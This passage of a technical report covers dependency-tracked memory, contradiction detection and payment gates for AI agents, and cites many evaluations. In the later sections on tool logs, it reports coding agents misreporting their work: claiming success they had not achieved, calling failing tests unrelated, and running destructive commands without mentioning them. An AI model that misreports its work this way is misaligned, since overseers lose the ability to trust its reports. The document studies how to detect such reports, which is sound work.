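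| Test | Searching the text | Record, structured updates | Difference with raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, first two edits all correct | 36–51% | 51–63% | At most 2.3 points |
| ReviseQA, all seven edits correct | 12–28% | 16–35% | At most 1.9 points |
| Replaced facts, one fact needed | 46–95% | 94–98% | At most 1.5 points |
| Replaced facts, several facts needed | 4–13% | 64–74% | At most 1.5 points |

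The ranges cover the five models, but the raw-text comparison on replaced facts used only three models and the two shorter lists. Extraction barely reduced accuracy because GPT-4o read these texts nearly perfectly. In ReviseQA, GPT-4o issued a removal for 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that withdrew a relevant premise.

People often don't state changes as plainly as such texts do. The researchers also wrote a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers debug a failing system. Given full instructions and the current record, Claude Sonnet 4 identified exactly the right operations in 63% of turns. In the four turns where a claim's standing or the set of topics changed, its rate was only 30%, and GPT-4o's was 50%. This was a small test of older models, and partial errors don't always damage the map. But the turns that matter most for a gate were harder than average. On longer open-ended conversations,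 the record built from raw text scored 0.249 when a premise had been revised, compared with 0.202 for search, and had no clear advantage when every premise still stood.

He and colleagues prove that the claims still standing never conflict, but the proof covers only conflicts that the map records. If a later utterance gives a new value without explicitly contradicting the old one, the rules log it as another observation. The ledger's "open" and the email's "cancelled" could therefore both remain standing.

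The map also differs from Doyle's system in a way that could cause false blocks. Doyle's system allows a node several justifications, any one of which is enough. Here, each claim has a single list, *support* adds new evidence to that list, and the check requires everything on it to hold. If a delivery note and a warehouse photo both show that the goods arrived, withdrawing the photo would make the claim fail even though the note is enough. Adding evidence can therefore make a claim more likely to fail. Storing a separate list for each separate reason would fix this.

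### Withdrawing conclusions far from the failure

The search for affected conclusions has to include indirect dependents as well as direct ones. In 64 test cases, He and colleagues withdrew one step of a chain of reasoning and looked for everything that depended on it. Checking only direct dependents gave the complete answer in 13 cases, and following the links to the end gave it in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it received only the relevant chain, so having the chain recorded provides much of the benefit.

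*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an agent has no record of what a claim rests on. The paper's simulated agents publish objects such as software libraries, which pass verification only if everything they depend on passes. In one history, a library uses a model signed with a key, and all three pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory contains an accurate note that the library passed, but the note includes nothing about the key.

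Their system, Tether, adds a field to each stored verdict listing the exact versions it rests on. Before the agent reads its memory, software searches the entire store. If anything a "passed" verdict rests on has failed or has a newer version on record, the software shows that verdict as not established, and the agent can run the check again. In this report's terms, the claim becomes unknown. "Payable" should also become unknown when the order's status no longer holds, because the company might still owe the money for some other reason.

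The researchers tested Tether with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna on 2,903 decisions about whether to publish:

| Method | Published despite a failure further up the chain | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| Verify everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Same memory without links | 62% | 0.27 |
| Discard every verdict older than the latest failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether thus needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. A model that read more carefully couldn't have made up for the missing links in the memory without them, because the text the agent saw often didn't mention the failure. In those cases, when the agent relied on an outdated "passed" without checking, it published 645 of 657 objects. Even with a record of the failure in view, it published 199 of 318, so a model may not connect relevant facts even when it sees them together.

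Tether recalculates which verdicts to withdraw each time the agent reads its memory. When the researchers stored the withdrawn values instead, the share of bad publications rose from 0.3% to 2.0%, because the model later treated those values as reports from a user or tool. A record should therefore store evidence and links permanently and calculate the states from them.

The newer-version rule caused some unnecessary work by withdrawing 9.6% of the "passed" verdicts that were still correct. Repeating the check didn't fix this, because the newer version was still on record at the next reading. In a payment system, the rule could lead to repeated calls to the same supplier because the company had reissued a form.

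Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use graded states instead of just withdrawing a conclusion. A memory can be active, in need of verification, of historical interest only, or superseded. The type of link determines which state a dependent memory receives. If "order 17 is open" is superseded, a claim it supports, such as "payable", needs verification, and a decision that used that claim becomes historical. Marking a decision as historical suits one that someone has already carried out. A scheduled payment would need a different rule, because the gate can still stop it.

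On 300 questions about 100 small cases, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Following dependencies accounted for less than half of that advantage. Without that step, the system made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the user's question cut accuracy to 83%, below the best alternative. Each case had only six old memories and the model received up to five entries at a time, so the new evidence was usually among them even without following dependencies. Tether's much larger effect appeared in long histories, where the evidence and the conclusion rarely came up together.

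### What to store, and where

A claim is commonly stored as a triple of subject, relation and value, such as "order 17 / status / open". *NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) uses this format for facts that a model extracts from conversations, and its rules treat relations differently depending on how many values they can have. A person usually works at one place, so a new employer conflicts with the old one, but "speaks French" doesn't conflict with "speaks German". Orders need the same distinction, because an order has one status at a time but may have several deliveries.

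The software also has to decide when two values are the same. NeuSymMS treats text values as equal if they are at least 85% similar, which is sensible for a misspelt employer's name, but identifiers such as bank account numbers need exact matching. A German account number in the international format has 22 characters. On the usual measure, two numbers that differ in three characters are still 86% similar, so a fraudster's account might pass as the supplier's.

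The unit should also include whatever limits the claim. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies facts about software by the part concerned, the property, the branch of the code and the environment, so different settings in testing and production don't count as a conflict. For an order, the equivalent limits are the time and perhaps the legal entity. It also helps to store "the ledger lists order 17 as open" separately from "order 17 is open". The first remains true even if the second turns out to be false, and an auditor will want to see it.

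Keeping the record outside the prompt may also improve the model's answers. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* compares an agent that keeps its evidence in an outside file with one that collects papers only in its prompt, using the same model and search tools. The agent with the file agreed with expert labels more often on four of five sets of claims. The gap was widest on nuclear physics, where the agent with the file agreed with the labels 52% of the time and the other agent 18%. The other agent declined to answer 71% of the time on that set. On the fifth set, which covered biology, the agent with the file agreed 72% of the time and the other agent 74%.

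*SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the separation further. Its agent explores a long document and saves short statements, each with a pointer to the passage it came from. When it answers, it works only from those statements, without the log of its search. The researchers report accuracy on a par with leading long-context models, using up to eight times fewer tokens. The pointers make each statement easy to check against the text. But if the agent never saved the clause that lets the buyer cancel an order, its answer can't account for that clause, and no pointer would reveal the gap.

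When a claim changes, it's safer to mark the old version as superseded than to delete or rewrite it. In the PACMI tests, a method that had a model rewrite memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI. An agent may need to answer such questions when, for example, someone disputes a payment and asks what the record contained at the time. Keeping the old claim also makes it possible to restore it if the update turns out to be wrong.

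To mark a claim as superseded, a system still has to decide which version to accept. For facts with a single value, Sultan and colleagues accept the latest one. That works when a user moves to a new city, but it is the wrong rule for a bank account, where the latest value may come from a fraudster's email.

LatticeMind compares the strength of the evidence first, then its date, and asks a model only if both are tied. It marks each item as *proposed*, *confirmed*, *contested* or *superseded*, and keeps the losing claim in memory. On 75 questions with conflicting sources, it answered 97% correctly, compared with 63% for a single model that read all the evidence at once. The researchers had removed labels such as "authoritative source", so the system had to judge the content.

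Each of those questions had one correct answer, which the system had to find. A payment gate can also wait. If LatticeMind's rules ranked the ledger above an email, they would mark "order 17 is open" as confirmed and "order 17 is cancelled" as contested, and a gate that read only the confirmed claims would pay. The gate has to check the evidence on both sides, as with Belnap's values.

### Two documents, one witness

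In the earlier forged-email example, the supplier file matches the email only because a clerk copied the new account number from it. If two documents are each right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and the number had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, then their agreement raises that chance to about 99.7%. A copied entry adds no evidence, so the chance should stay at 95%. Treating the copy as independent evidence makes the risk of error appear to be about 1 in 360 instead of 1 in 20.

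Agents make this worse by repeating each other. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, observe that repeating a false claim can make it look well supported. They cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered some questions correctly, then got 57% of them wrong after a misleading group discussion was added to its memory.

Merging duplicates helps only partly. If the same value for the same property recurs, LatticeMind adds the new source to the existing entry instead of creating a second one. This stops a gate from counting duplicate entries, but the entry may still list the email and the supplier file as two sources. Grounded Continuation keeps a separate record of each assertion of a claim, which preserves who said what. But withdrawing the email would leave the clerk's copy in place unless the map also linked the copy to the email.

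A better test would use De Kleer's labels to count separate sources. If the record notes that the file entry came from the email, both routes to the account number have the label {email} and count as one source. Calling the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the email arrived would add a second set that shares no member with the first. A gate could require two such sets before accepting a change of bank account. Clerks who copy a number rarely note where it came from, so the gate should treat documents as copies unless there is evidence that they have separate origins.

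### Links that nobody recorded

Every guarantee in these systems depends on the links being right. Software can find everything recorded as depending on "order 17 is open", but it can't find a conclusion if nobody recorded that it depends on the order. A false link causes an unnecessary check or a false block, while a missing link leaves an outdated conclusion marked as supported, so the system can miss a response it should have withheld or flagged.

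Tether's main results came from histories in which users described the dependencies in the same message that asked for verification. Its model then recorded 99.8% of them. For a further test, Wang and colleagues moved the descriptions to separate sessions:

| When the user described the dependencies | Links recorded | Published despite a failure further up the chain |
|---|---|---|
| With the request to verify | 100% | 0.6% |
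| One verification session earlier | 84% | 9.4% |
| Two verification sessions later | 66% | 22.1% |

When the record contained the whole chain, the agent published 1 of 370 failing objects, but when a link was missing, it published 40 of 81. The method of withdrawing verdicts still worked, and nearly all the bad publications came from gaps in the record. The exact figure in the last row is uncertain because it is based on few simulated histories, but deleting links at random in the main test gave a similar pattern, with 5.8% bad publications when 5% of links were deleted and 21.2% when 20% were deleted.

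The model can also fail to record the event that should trigger a withdrawal. With the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Tether published 30% of the objects that had a failure further up the chain. About half of these errors involved a missing link, and the rest a failure that the model never wrote down, often because the user mentioned it only in passing. The researchers conclude that an agent should verify everything if its links may be incomplete and even one bad publication is unacceptable.

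Extraction was also the weak point in LatticeMind. The researchers trained small add-ons for a language model to extract facts from notes on software projects, compare competing claims and update the memory. On projects the add-ons had not seen, comparing and updating scored a perfect 1.00, while extraction averaged 0.30. A two-stage procedure that first selected the properties the notes supported and then filled in their values raised the extraction score to 0.48.

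One response is to look for missing links when the agent is about to use a claim. TRACE does this for an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the shared plan. Some changes explicitly replace an earlier entry. Others only remove something the entry relied on, as when a new destination makes a saved train recommendation useless. To find the second kind, a model lists later events that might affect each saved item, and another step then checks each pair of event and item against its sources. TRACE also checks the agent's permissions, the item's date, its relevance to the task and whether it has a traceable source.

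TRACE scored 52% on a test of these indirect changes with one Qwen model, compared with 30% for the best of five simpler methods. With Gemini-3-flash, it scored 89%, compared with 70%. Removing the search for indirect changes lowered the Qwen version's score by 26 points. TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler methods, and on a smaller sample its score fell from 73% to 43% as the agent's absence grew longer. It had no consistent advantage when later entries explicitly replaced earlier ones, because ordinary memory systems already handled those cases. A late search can therefore recover some missing links, but it misses many and becomes less reliable as more events accumulate.

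For a few high-stakes actions, a person can write the list of premises once, instead of having the model extract it each time. The list for payments might include the order's status, receipt of the goods and a verified bank account. The software then creates those three entries for each invoice, and the model only has to find evidence for them. If it finds no evidence that the account was verified, that entry stays marked as unknown, whereas a list written by the model might omit it.

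## Detecting contradictions within one run

The system can mark the status of order 17 as contradictory only after it detects that the ledger and the supplier's email conflict. The agent may have read the ledger at step 3 and the email at step 30. One way to detect the conflict is to compare what the agent has already read or written in the same run, such as two sentences of an answer, an answer and an earlier step, the reasoning and the final answer, or a report and the log of tool calls.

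Niels Mündler and colleagues used an early version of this approach in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023). They had a model write two sentences for the same place in a short encyclopaedia-style text, then asked a model whether the two contradicted each other. Judging one pair at a time is still common, but an agent's run includes emails, database entries, test logs and long stretches of reasoning. Conflicting statements are therefore often far apart, and a conflict may involve more than two of them.

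### Making claims comparable

The first step is to split the text into claims. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a paper on mental-health chatbots, uses a prompt to have a model copy out each factual statement and note its entities and quantities. The prompt excludes opinions and sets a range of 5 to 15 statements. That range would suit a chat reply better than an agent's run. A report with 40 claims would lose at least 25 of them, and a two-line message might lead the model to pad the list.

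Next, each claim has to make sense on its own. Suppose the supplier's email of 4 March reads "It was cancelled yesterday." Nobody can check that sentence against the ledger without knowing what "it" is and when "yesterday" was. A version that can be checked is "The supplier cancelled order 17 on 3 March, according to its email of 4 March." Amounts also need context. An invoice for 4,800 euros before tax and a bank request for 5,712 euros agree if the tax rate is 19%.

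A language model usually does this rewriting, and it can make mistakes. If the model takes "it" to mean order 71, the software will miss the real conflict and may report a false one. The record should keep the original sentence next to the rewritten claim so a person can compare them.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) check a claim against a later observation only if both concern the same target, under the same conditions and in the same state, allowing for any changes in between. This rule also works well as a general test of whether two statements are comparable. For example, "the tests pass" and "the tests fail" conflict only if they describe the same tests on the same version of the code.

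### Choosing which pairs to compare

A run with *n* claims has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of claims, so 40 claims make 780 pairs. If the check wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of consistent pairs, a run of 40 claims with no contradictions will produce about eight false alarms. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms is about 1 in 2,500. A run with 400 claims has 79,800 pairs and would produce about 800 false alarms.

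Most of these comparisons are pointless, since "the invoice is for 4,800 euros" can't conflict with "the warehouse closes at six". The software can group claims by subject and property and compare only within groups. Eight groups of five claims contain 80 pairs, so the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.8.

Grouping can hide contradictions, because claims in different groups are never compared. If one claim is filed under "order 17" and another under the supplier's own reference number for the same order, a conflict between them will go unnoticed however good the judge is. A table of known aliases helps with identifiers. For looser wording, the software can also compare claims whose meanings are close according to an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that their similarity can be measured. It makes sense to include doubtful pairs at this stage and judge them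 strictly at the next, since a later check can't recover a pair that was left out.

### Judging a pair

*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither, which is called neutral. Take the premise "The supplier cancelled order 17 on 3 March, and the order has stayed cancelled since":

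| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| Order 17 is cancelled | Entails |
| Order 17 is open | Contradicts |
| The goods for order 17 arrived | Neutral |

Small classifiers trained on labelled sentence pairs can detect contradictions quickly. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so a pair needs a closer look when the classifier finds a contradiction in only one order. Entailment doesn't have to hold both ways. For example, "The goods arrived on Tuesday" entails "the goods arrived", but not the reverse.

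The labels describe how two texts relate, which doesn't determine what state a claim should have in the record. For example, the claim "The goods arrived" is neutral with respect to the email but supported by the delivery note.

A general language model can also act as the judge. It can read more than two sentences at once and follow instructions about what counts as a contradiction, so the wording of those instructions matters. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tell their judges to look for parts of a response that cannot both be true, and not to count factual errors, unverifiable claims or failures to follow the user's request.

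Other prompts are looser. *LogicTrack* (2026), which audits models' reasoning with formal logic, includes a prompt with a worked example about a round dog and a green cat. The prompt classes the statement "we don't know if cat is round" as inconsistent because the context doesn't contain it. But the statement fairly describes what the context leaves open, and nothing in the context conflicts with it. A gate that used such a prompt would treat unknown claims as contradictory, and might penalise an agent for admitting it doesn't know something.

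Some cases are unclear under any instructions. *RankJudge* (2026) generates conversations with planted flaws to test judges. One type is a subtle contradiction, as when an assistant calls something the "primary factor" and later "one of several factors". Both descriptions can be true, since the primary factor can be one of several. The change still matters if a decision depended on the stronger wording, so it may be better to treat it as a revision of the claim than as a contradiction.

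Ordinary code should compare numbers, dates and identifiers, because language models are less dependable at it. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that many models misjudged which of two American places lies further east, because the longitudes are negative and −82 is greater than −91. Once code has parsed "EUR 4.800,00" and "4,800 euros" into the same format, comparing them takes no judgement. The parsing needs care, though, because "4/3" means 4 March in Germany and April 3 in the United States.

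| Kind of claim | Suitable check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts, dates, account numbers | Rule in code | Different formats, units or tax treatment |
| Orderings, and company rules that link several claims | Graph or logic solver | Wrong translation from the text |
| Short statements about the same thing | Inference classifier | Missing context |
| Qualified statements and long passages | Language model as judge | Missed conflicts, cost |
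| Statements about the agent's own actions | Rule over the tool log, then a judge for scope | Log entry for a different version or target |

### Conflicts that no single pair contains

Suppose the record contains three claims about events A, B and C: A happened before B, B happened before C, and C happened before A. Any two of them can be true together, so even a perfect pairwise check would find no contradiction. But all three cannot be true, because A would have to happen before itself.

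The same thing happens with ordinary business rules. Take the claims "order 17 is cancelled", "the company pays invoices only for open orders" and "the company will pay the invoice for order 17 under its rules". Any two of them can be true together, but all three can't. Checking every group of three with a language model isn't practical, since 40 claims make 9,880 groups, and a conflict can also involve four claims or ten.

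For each claim that one event came before another, software can draw an arrow from the earlier event to the later one. If the arrows form a loop, the claims conflict. Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds every group of events connected by loops, in time proportional to the number of events and arrows. It doesn't show which arrow is wrong, because removing any one arrow breaks a simple loop. Finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks all the loops is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. A gate rarely needs to find that set, because a loop is enough reason to hold back an action that depends on the order of events.

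A logic solver handles a wider range of claims. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method in which a language model translates each of its answers about a case into formal statements. After each answer, a solver checks whether all the statements so far can be true together. If they can't, it returns a conflicting subset, known as an unsatisfiable core, which the system uses to guide the repair. A core is much like one of De Kleer's nogoods, except that it consists of the answers themselves instead of the assumptions behind them.

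The solver's verdict is reliable only if the translation is accurate. If the model turns "we pay invoices for open orders" into "we pay invoices *only* for open orders", the solver will correctly derive a conflict from a rule the company doesn't have. The paper keeps its formal language simple partly to reduce such errors. For a few important rules, a person can write the formal version once and leave the model to fill in the order number and dates.

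Models do produce such loops. Lin and Tao's group asked models to compare the birth dates of 20 historical figures, two at a time, and measured how far the answers were from fitting any single order, with 0% meaning a perfect fit. GPT-4o scored 1.1% on recent figures but 13.7% on older ones, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.1% and 9.5%. Each answer looked reasonable alone, and it was only possible to tell that some were wrong by checking them together.

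In a separate test, the same researchers checked whether models notice a contradiction in what they read. They gave each model a list of contradictory statements about the relative positions of fictional places, as many statements as there were places. They then asked for the relation between two of the places and allowed the model to reply that the information was inconsistent. The table gives the share of 380 samples in which the model did so:

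| Model | Recognised the contradiction |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.42% |
| o1-mini | 91.32% |
| o4-mini | 98.95% |

The models that reason before answering did better, probably because noticing the conflict requires working through the whole chain. But every sample was contradictory, so the test did not measure false alarms, and a model that always replied "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. The 380 samples also match the number of ordered pairs among 20 places, the size of the researchers' other fictional map, so they may all come from one list of statements. If they do, the percentages are less certain than 380 independent samples would suggest. The models are also at least a year old. Current reasoning models would probably do well on short, explicit lists like these, but they are less likely to do as well on a contradiction in a long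 document.

### Contradictions in long documents

The October 2026 study by Liu and colleagues tested this on current models. It compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general language model, with five *decision models*, which choose from fixed answers and give a probability for each instead of writing text. The part on logical inconsistency has 1,646 items from two sources. ContraDoc has 891 news articles, encyclopaedia entries and stories, and its creators planted a contradiction in about half of them. ROSCOE has 755 chains of reasoning, 89 of which human annotators marked as contradictory. Each model read the whole text and answered whether it contradicted itself.

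The researchers score the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of contradictory texts that a judge flags and the share of consistent texts that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. Gpt-6-sol scored 77.14%, and the best decision model, from Perplexity, scored 73.28%. The errors behind those averages are more informative:

| Judge | Documents: contradictions missed | Documents: false alarms | Reasoning: contradictions missed | Reasoning: false alarms |
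|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol (OpenAI) | 31% | 13% | 63% | 7% |
| pplx (Perplexity) | 45% | 5% | 58% | 7% |
| gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | 56% | 8% | 70% | 8% |
| jev (TypeSafe AI) | 49% | 14% | 81% | 4% |
| clef (Cloudflare) | 73% | 1% | 62% | 9% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 81% | 2% | 76% | 4% |

The best judge missed nearly a third of the planted contradictions in documents, and every judge missed more than half of the contradictions in reasoning. The ROSCOE label also covers incoherent reasoning, so some of the misses in reasoning may not strictly be contradictions. Still, when one of these judges finds no contradiction, that is only weak evidence that a long text is consistent. Detection also depended heavily on how the contradiction was inserted: the Perplexity model found 91% of the ContraDoc contradictions that were added as a new sentence, but only 32% of those that replaced an existing sentence.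 An added sentence presumably leaves the original statement in place for comparison, while a replacement may conflict only with something the text implies elsewhere.

Passing a decision model's least confident cases to another decision model improved accuracy on factual errors and on conflicts with a source text. It didn't help with logical inconsistency, where the best such arrangement sent no cases to the second model. The models tended to fail on the same items. Their confidence is also only a moderate guide to whether they are right. Across all the types of error in the study, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 69% of its mistakes.

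The decision models are cheaper and faster. Judging all 1,646 items cost about 3 cents with the Perplexity model and $4.48 with gpt-6-sol, and the average call took 0.28 seconds instead of 2.2. Judging 780 pairs one after another would therefore take under four minutes instead of almost half an hour. It seems sensible to use a cheap model on all the candidate pairs and a stronger one on the few claims that the next action depends on. Judging two short claims should also be easier than judging a whole document, though this study didn't test that.

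The record has to show which statements conflict, so a yes-or-no verdict on a document isn't enough. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, using the same ContraDoc documents, which average about 38 sentences. Earlier work had counted how often a model's list of suspect sentences included the right one, so a model that listed every sentence would get a perfect score. Tan and colleagues therefore also measure precision, the share of the listed sentences that are right, which would be under 3% for that model.

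Their method, redact-and-retry, asks the model for any inconsistent sentences in a document, deletes them, and asks again until the model finds no more. The model then reviews the collected sentences and keeps those that still seem inconsistent. In tests with GPT-4o and a Llama 3.2 model, redact-and-retry gave the best overall results for finding inconsistent sentences, but no method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained any inconsistency.

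The best-performing version must keep at least one sentence in the final review, so it can never clear a document that the model wrongly flagged at the start. The researchers also tried a version that can return an empty list, which changes the verdict to consistent. In a gate, that option could remove some false alarms, but it could also discard real conflicts. ContraDoc marks only the planted sentence as evidence, whereas the record must also include the sentence it conflicts with. In the invoice case, a list containing only the supplier's email would not show that the ledger conflicts with it.

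### Reasoning that disagrees with the answer

An agent might conclude in its reasoning that a payment should wait, then announce in its final message that it has scheduled the payment. To catch this, the software has to extract a conclusion from both the reasoning and the final message and compare them. Fixed rules often work for extracting the final answer. *LogicTrack* first looks for a box that the prompt asked the model to put around its answer, then for common phrases such as "the answer is". If it finds neither, it records the question as unanswered, which is useful because a failed extraction isn't a disagreement.

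Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, measured such disagreements in eight open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one example, the model's reasoning arrived at 70 but its final answer was 777. In the two smallest models, more than 30% of the cases they examined had such a mismatch. They examined only cases in which the model had already changed its answer after a change in the wording, the setting or a hint, so the rate across ordinary questions is probably much lower. The result is also weak evidence about large current models.

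The check also requires access to some of the model's reasoning. The researchers had the models skip their reasoning or keep it short, which saves time and money. Both settings made the answers less stable, and skipping the reasoning leaves nothing to compare. Companies that use a model through a provider may have a related problem if they receive only a summary of its reasoning, because a mismatch could then come from the summary rather than the reasoning itself.

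Agreement between reasoning and answer is weak evidence that either is right. In another of the examples, a model noted that its result wasn't among the options, guessed that there was a typing error and chose A anyway. In its final explanation, it presented A as the result of a calculation. Comparing the two conclusions would find no conflict, since both were A. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give an example from banking, in which a model correctly rejects a mortgage application but cites a maximum ratio of 0.7 when the guideline sets it at 0.6. The reasoning supports the answer, so only a comparison with the guideline would reveal the error. If the model repeated it, a later applicant with a ratio of 0.65 might wrongly get a loan.

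### Checking a report against the tool log

It is better to compare an agent's claims with its tool log than with its reasoning, because the agent's software writes the log automatically. If the agent reports that the tests passed and the log shows a failure, the report is wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives rules for this check. The agent counts as having run tests if it called a test program or ran a script of assertions. The tests failed if the test summary reports failures or the script crashed, and passed if the summary reports passes and no failures. Any other result counts as unknown. The agent counts as having claimed success if one of its last three messages says it succeeded and the final message doesn't hedge.

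These rules are simple enough for a gate to apply after every run, but they leave some room for interpretation. The original implementation classified 61.3% of runs as ones where the last test passed and the agent then claimed success. An independent implementation of the same rules classified 56.3% that way.

The rules would catch only a small part of the problem. Yang, He and colleagues collected 339 claims from real conversations in which a developer challenged a coding agent's report and the agent admitted the error. Only 21 (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check or lookup. In 69.3%, the agent overstated what it had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version in the log was the old one. In both cases, the test or status results were genuine but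 didn't establish what the agent claimed.

Rules can still handle some of this. A log entry for a test can include a fingerprint of the tested files, a short code that changes whenever the files do. If the agent then edits one of those files, "the current version passes the tests" becomes unknown until the tests run again. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build other agents, describes a case where this would have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

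Contradictions are harder to detect when the agent admits that a test failed. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests coding agents on software that grows in stages. Of 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent described the failure as unrelated or already present in 321 (87.5%). A check for false reports of success would pass these cases because the agent did mention the failure. But software can also check the claim that a test failed before the agent's change, by running the same test on the earlier version.

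A report can also mislead by leaving something out. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each agent's final message with its command log and counts, among other things, the runs in which the agent executed a destructive command without mentioning it. A pairwise check can't find such an omission, because there is no second statement to compare. The gate needs a list of actions that must always be reported, such as deleting files, sending messages or moving money. For each listed action in the log, it then has to check that the report mentions it.

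For claims that rules can't judge, a language model can read both the report and the log. In the study of coding agents' reports, the researchers built such a detector, FaithDetector, on GPT-6 Astra. It lists the checkable claims in a report and compares each with the log, guided by the types of error they had found. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They compared both with human annotations of 2,356 claims from 409 reports:

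| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro F1 (both classes combined) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Since both methods used the same model, the gain must come from the procedure. It plausibly helps both to check claims one by one and to know what to look for, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The same team designed the detector and made the annotations, which may favour the detector where a case is open to interpretation. The detector raised some false alarms by requiring too much proof. In one case, the agent reported that an installation had created a file. The log showed that the file was missing before and that the installation succeeded, and creating the file is a normal part of installing. The annotators accepted the claim, but the detector flagged it because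 nobody had looked at the file afterwards.

These errors are common enough to justify the effort. Of 435 reports from real coding sessions, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. One narrow kind of error was much rarer in the assays. In 12 runs, most of the 14 setups tested never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut. The results are compatible because the assays used small tasks with a known shortcut, whereas the study of real sessions counted every wrong or unsupported statement, including minor ones.

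Agents' reports of problems seem more reliable than their claims of success. In AgentSWE, the record didn't support nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they give some reason to check claims of success first.

Comparing an agent's report with the log can show whether the agent described its work accurately, but not whether the software works. In FeatureArc, even when an agent's own tests passed, the hidden tests for that stage failed in 28.7% of cases if the previous stage had succeeded and in 75.5% if the previous stage had failed.

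### Apparent contradictions

Two claims can look incompatible when both are true, or when the agent no longer holds one of them. This probably happens most often because something changed, as when an order is open on Monday and cancelled on Thursday. In programming, it is normal for a test to fail and then pass after a repair. If both claims are dated, the software can treat the newer one as an update.

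It shouldn't do so automatically, because a later date doesn't show that anything happened in between. If the ledger listed an order as open on Monday and an email from Thursday describes it as cancelled since January, the two conflict. A good rule is to look for an event that explains the change, such as a cancellation notice or an edit to the file, and to leave the conflict in place if the record contains no such event.

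Differences in scope can also make compatible claims look contradictory. "The supplier delivers within two days" and "the supplier delivers within a week" may refer to different countries. "The goods arrived" may refer to the first of two deliveries, and "the goods are missing" to the second. The remedy is to add the missing scope to each claim, but it has to come from the sources. A language model asked to reconcile two conflicting sentences can nearly always invent a distinction, and each invented distinction hides a real contradiction.

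An agent's reasoning also contains hypotheses that it later drops. It may write "perhaps the clerk entered the wrong order", check, and find that the entry was right. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of how models reason towards explanations, tells its judge to count a step as an unresolved contradiction only if a later step conflicts with it and the model never acknowledges or corrects this. The judge receives all the steps at once, so it can find a correction made several steps later. For an agent, it is also worth checking whether it acted on the hypothesis before dropping it, because correcting its own notes isn't enough if it has already told the supplier about a wrong entry.

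Finally, an agent can report an opinion without sharing it. "The supplier says that order 17 is cancelled" doesn't contradict "order 17 is open", since the supplier may be mistaken. A check that removes "the supplier says" would wrongly flag a contradiction. Ignoring all quoted statements would be worse, because it would discard the only evidence against the ledger. Like the ledger entry, the supplier's statement should be recorded as a separate claim and linked to the order's status as evidence against "open".

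### Recording the result

A detected conflict makes a claim contradictory only if there is evidence on both sides, as with the ledger and the email in the invoice case. If the agent reports that the tests passed but the log shows that they failed, only the log is evidence about the tests. "The tests failed" is therefore supported, and the gate should send the report back for correction instead of asking anyone to settle a dispute. If the tests passed on the developer's computer but the same version failed on the company's server, there is a real disagreement to investigate.

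When an agent reports more than the log shows, without contradicting it, the claim is unknown. In one case from Yang, He and colleagues, an agent tested a plugin only with a simulated service and announced that it would start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it, but until then nothing in the log had proved or disproved the claim.

When several claims conflict, the record's entry for the conflict should name all of them. If three claims about the order of events form a loop, any two of them are evidence against the third, and the record should treat all three as contradictory until someone finds the wrong one. Every conclusion that depends on them then needs to be rechecked, which the recorded justifications make possible. The entry should include only the claims needed to produce the conflict, so that one wrong date doesn't make much of the record unusable. A solver's core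 may contain extra claims, but the software can test each claim in turn and drop it if the remaining claims still conflict.

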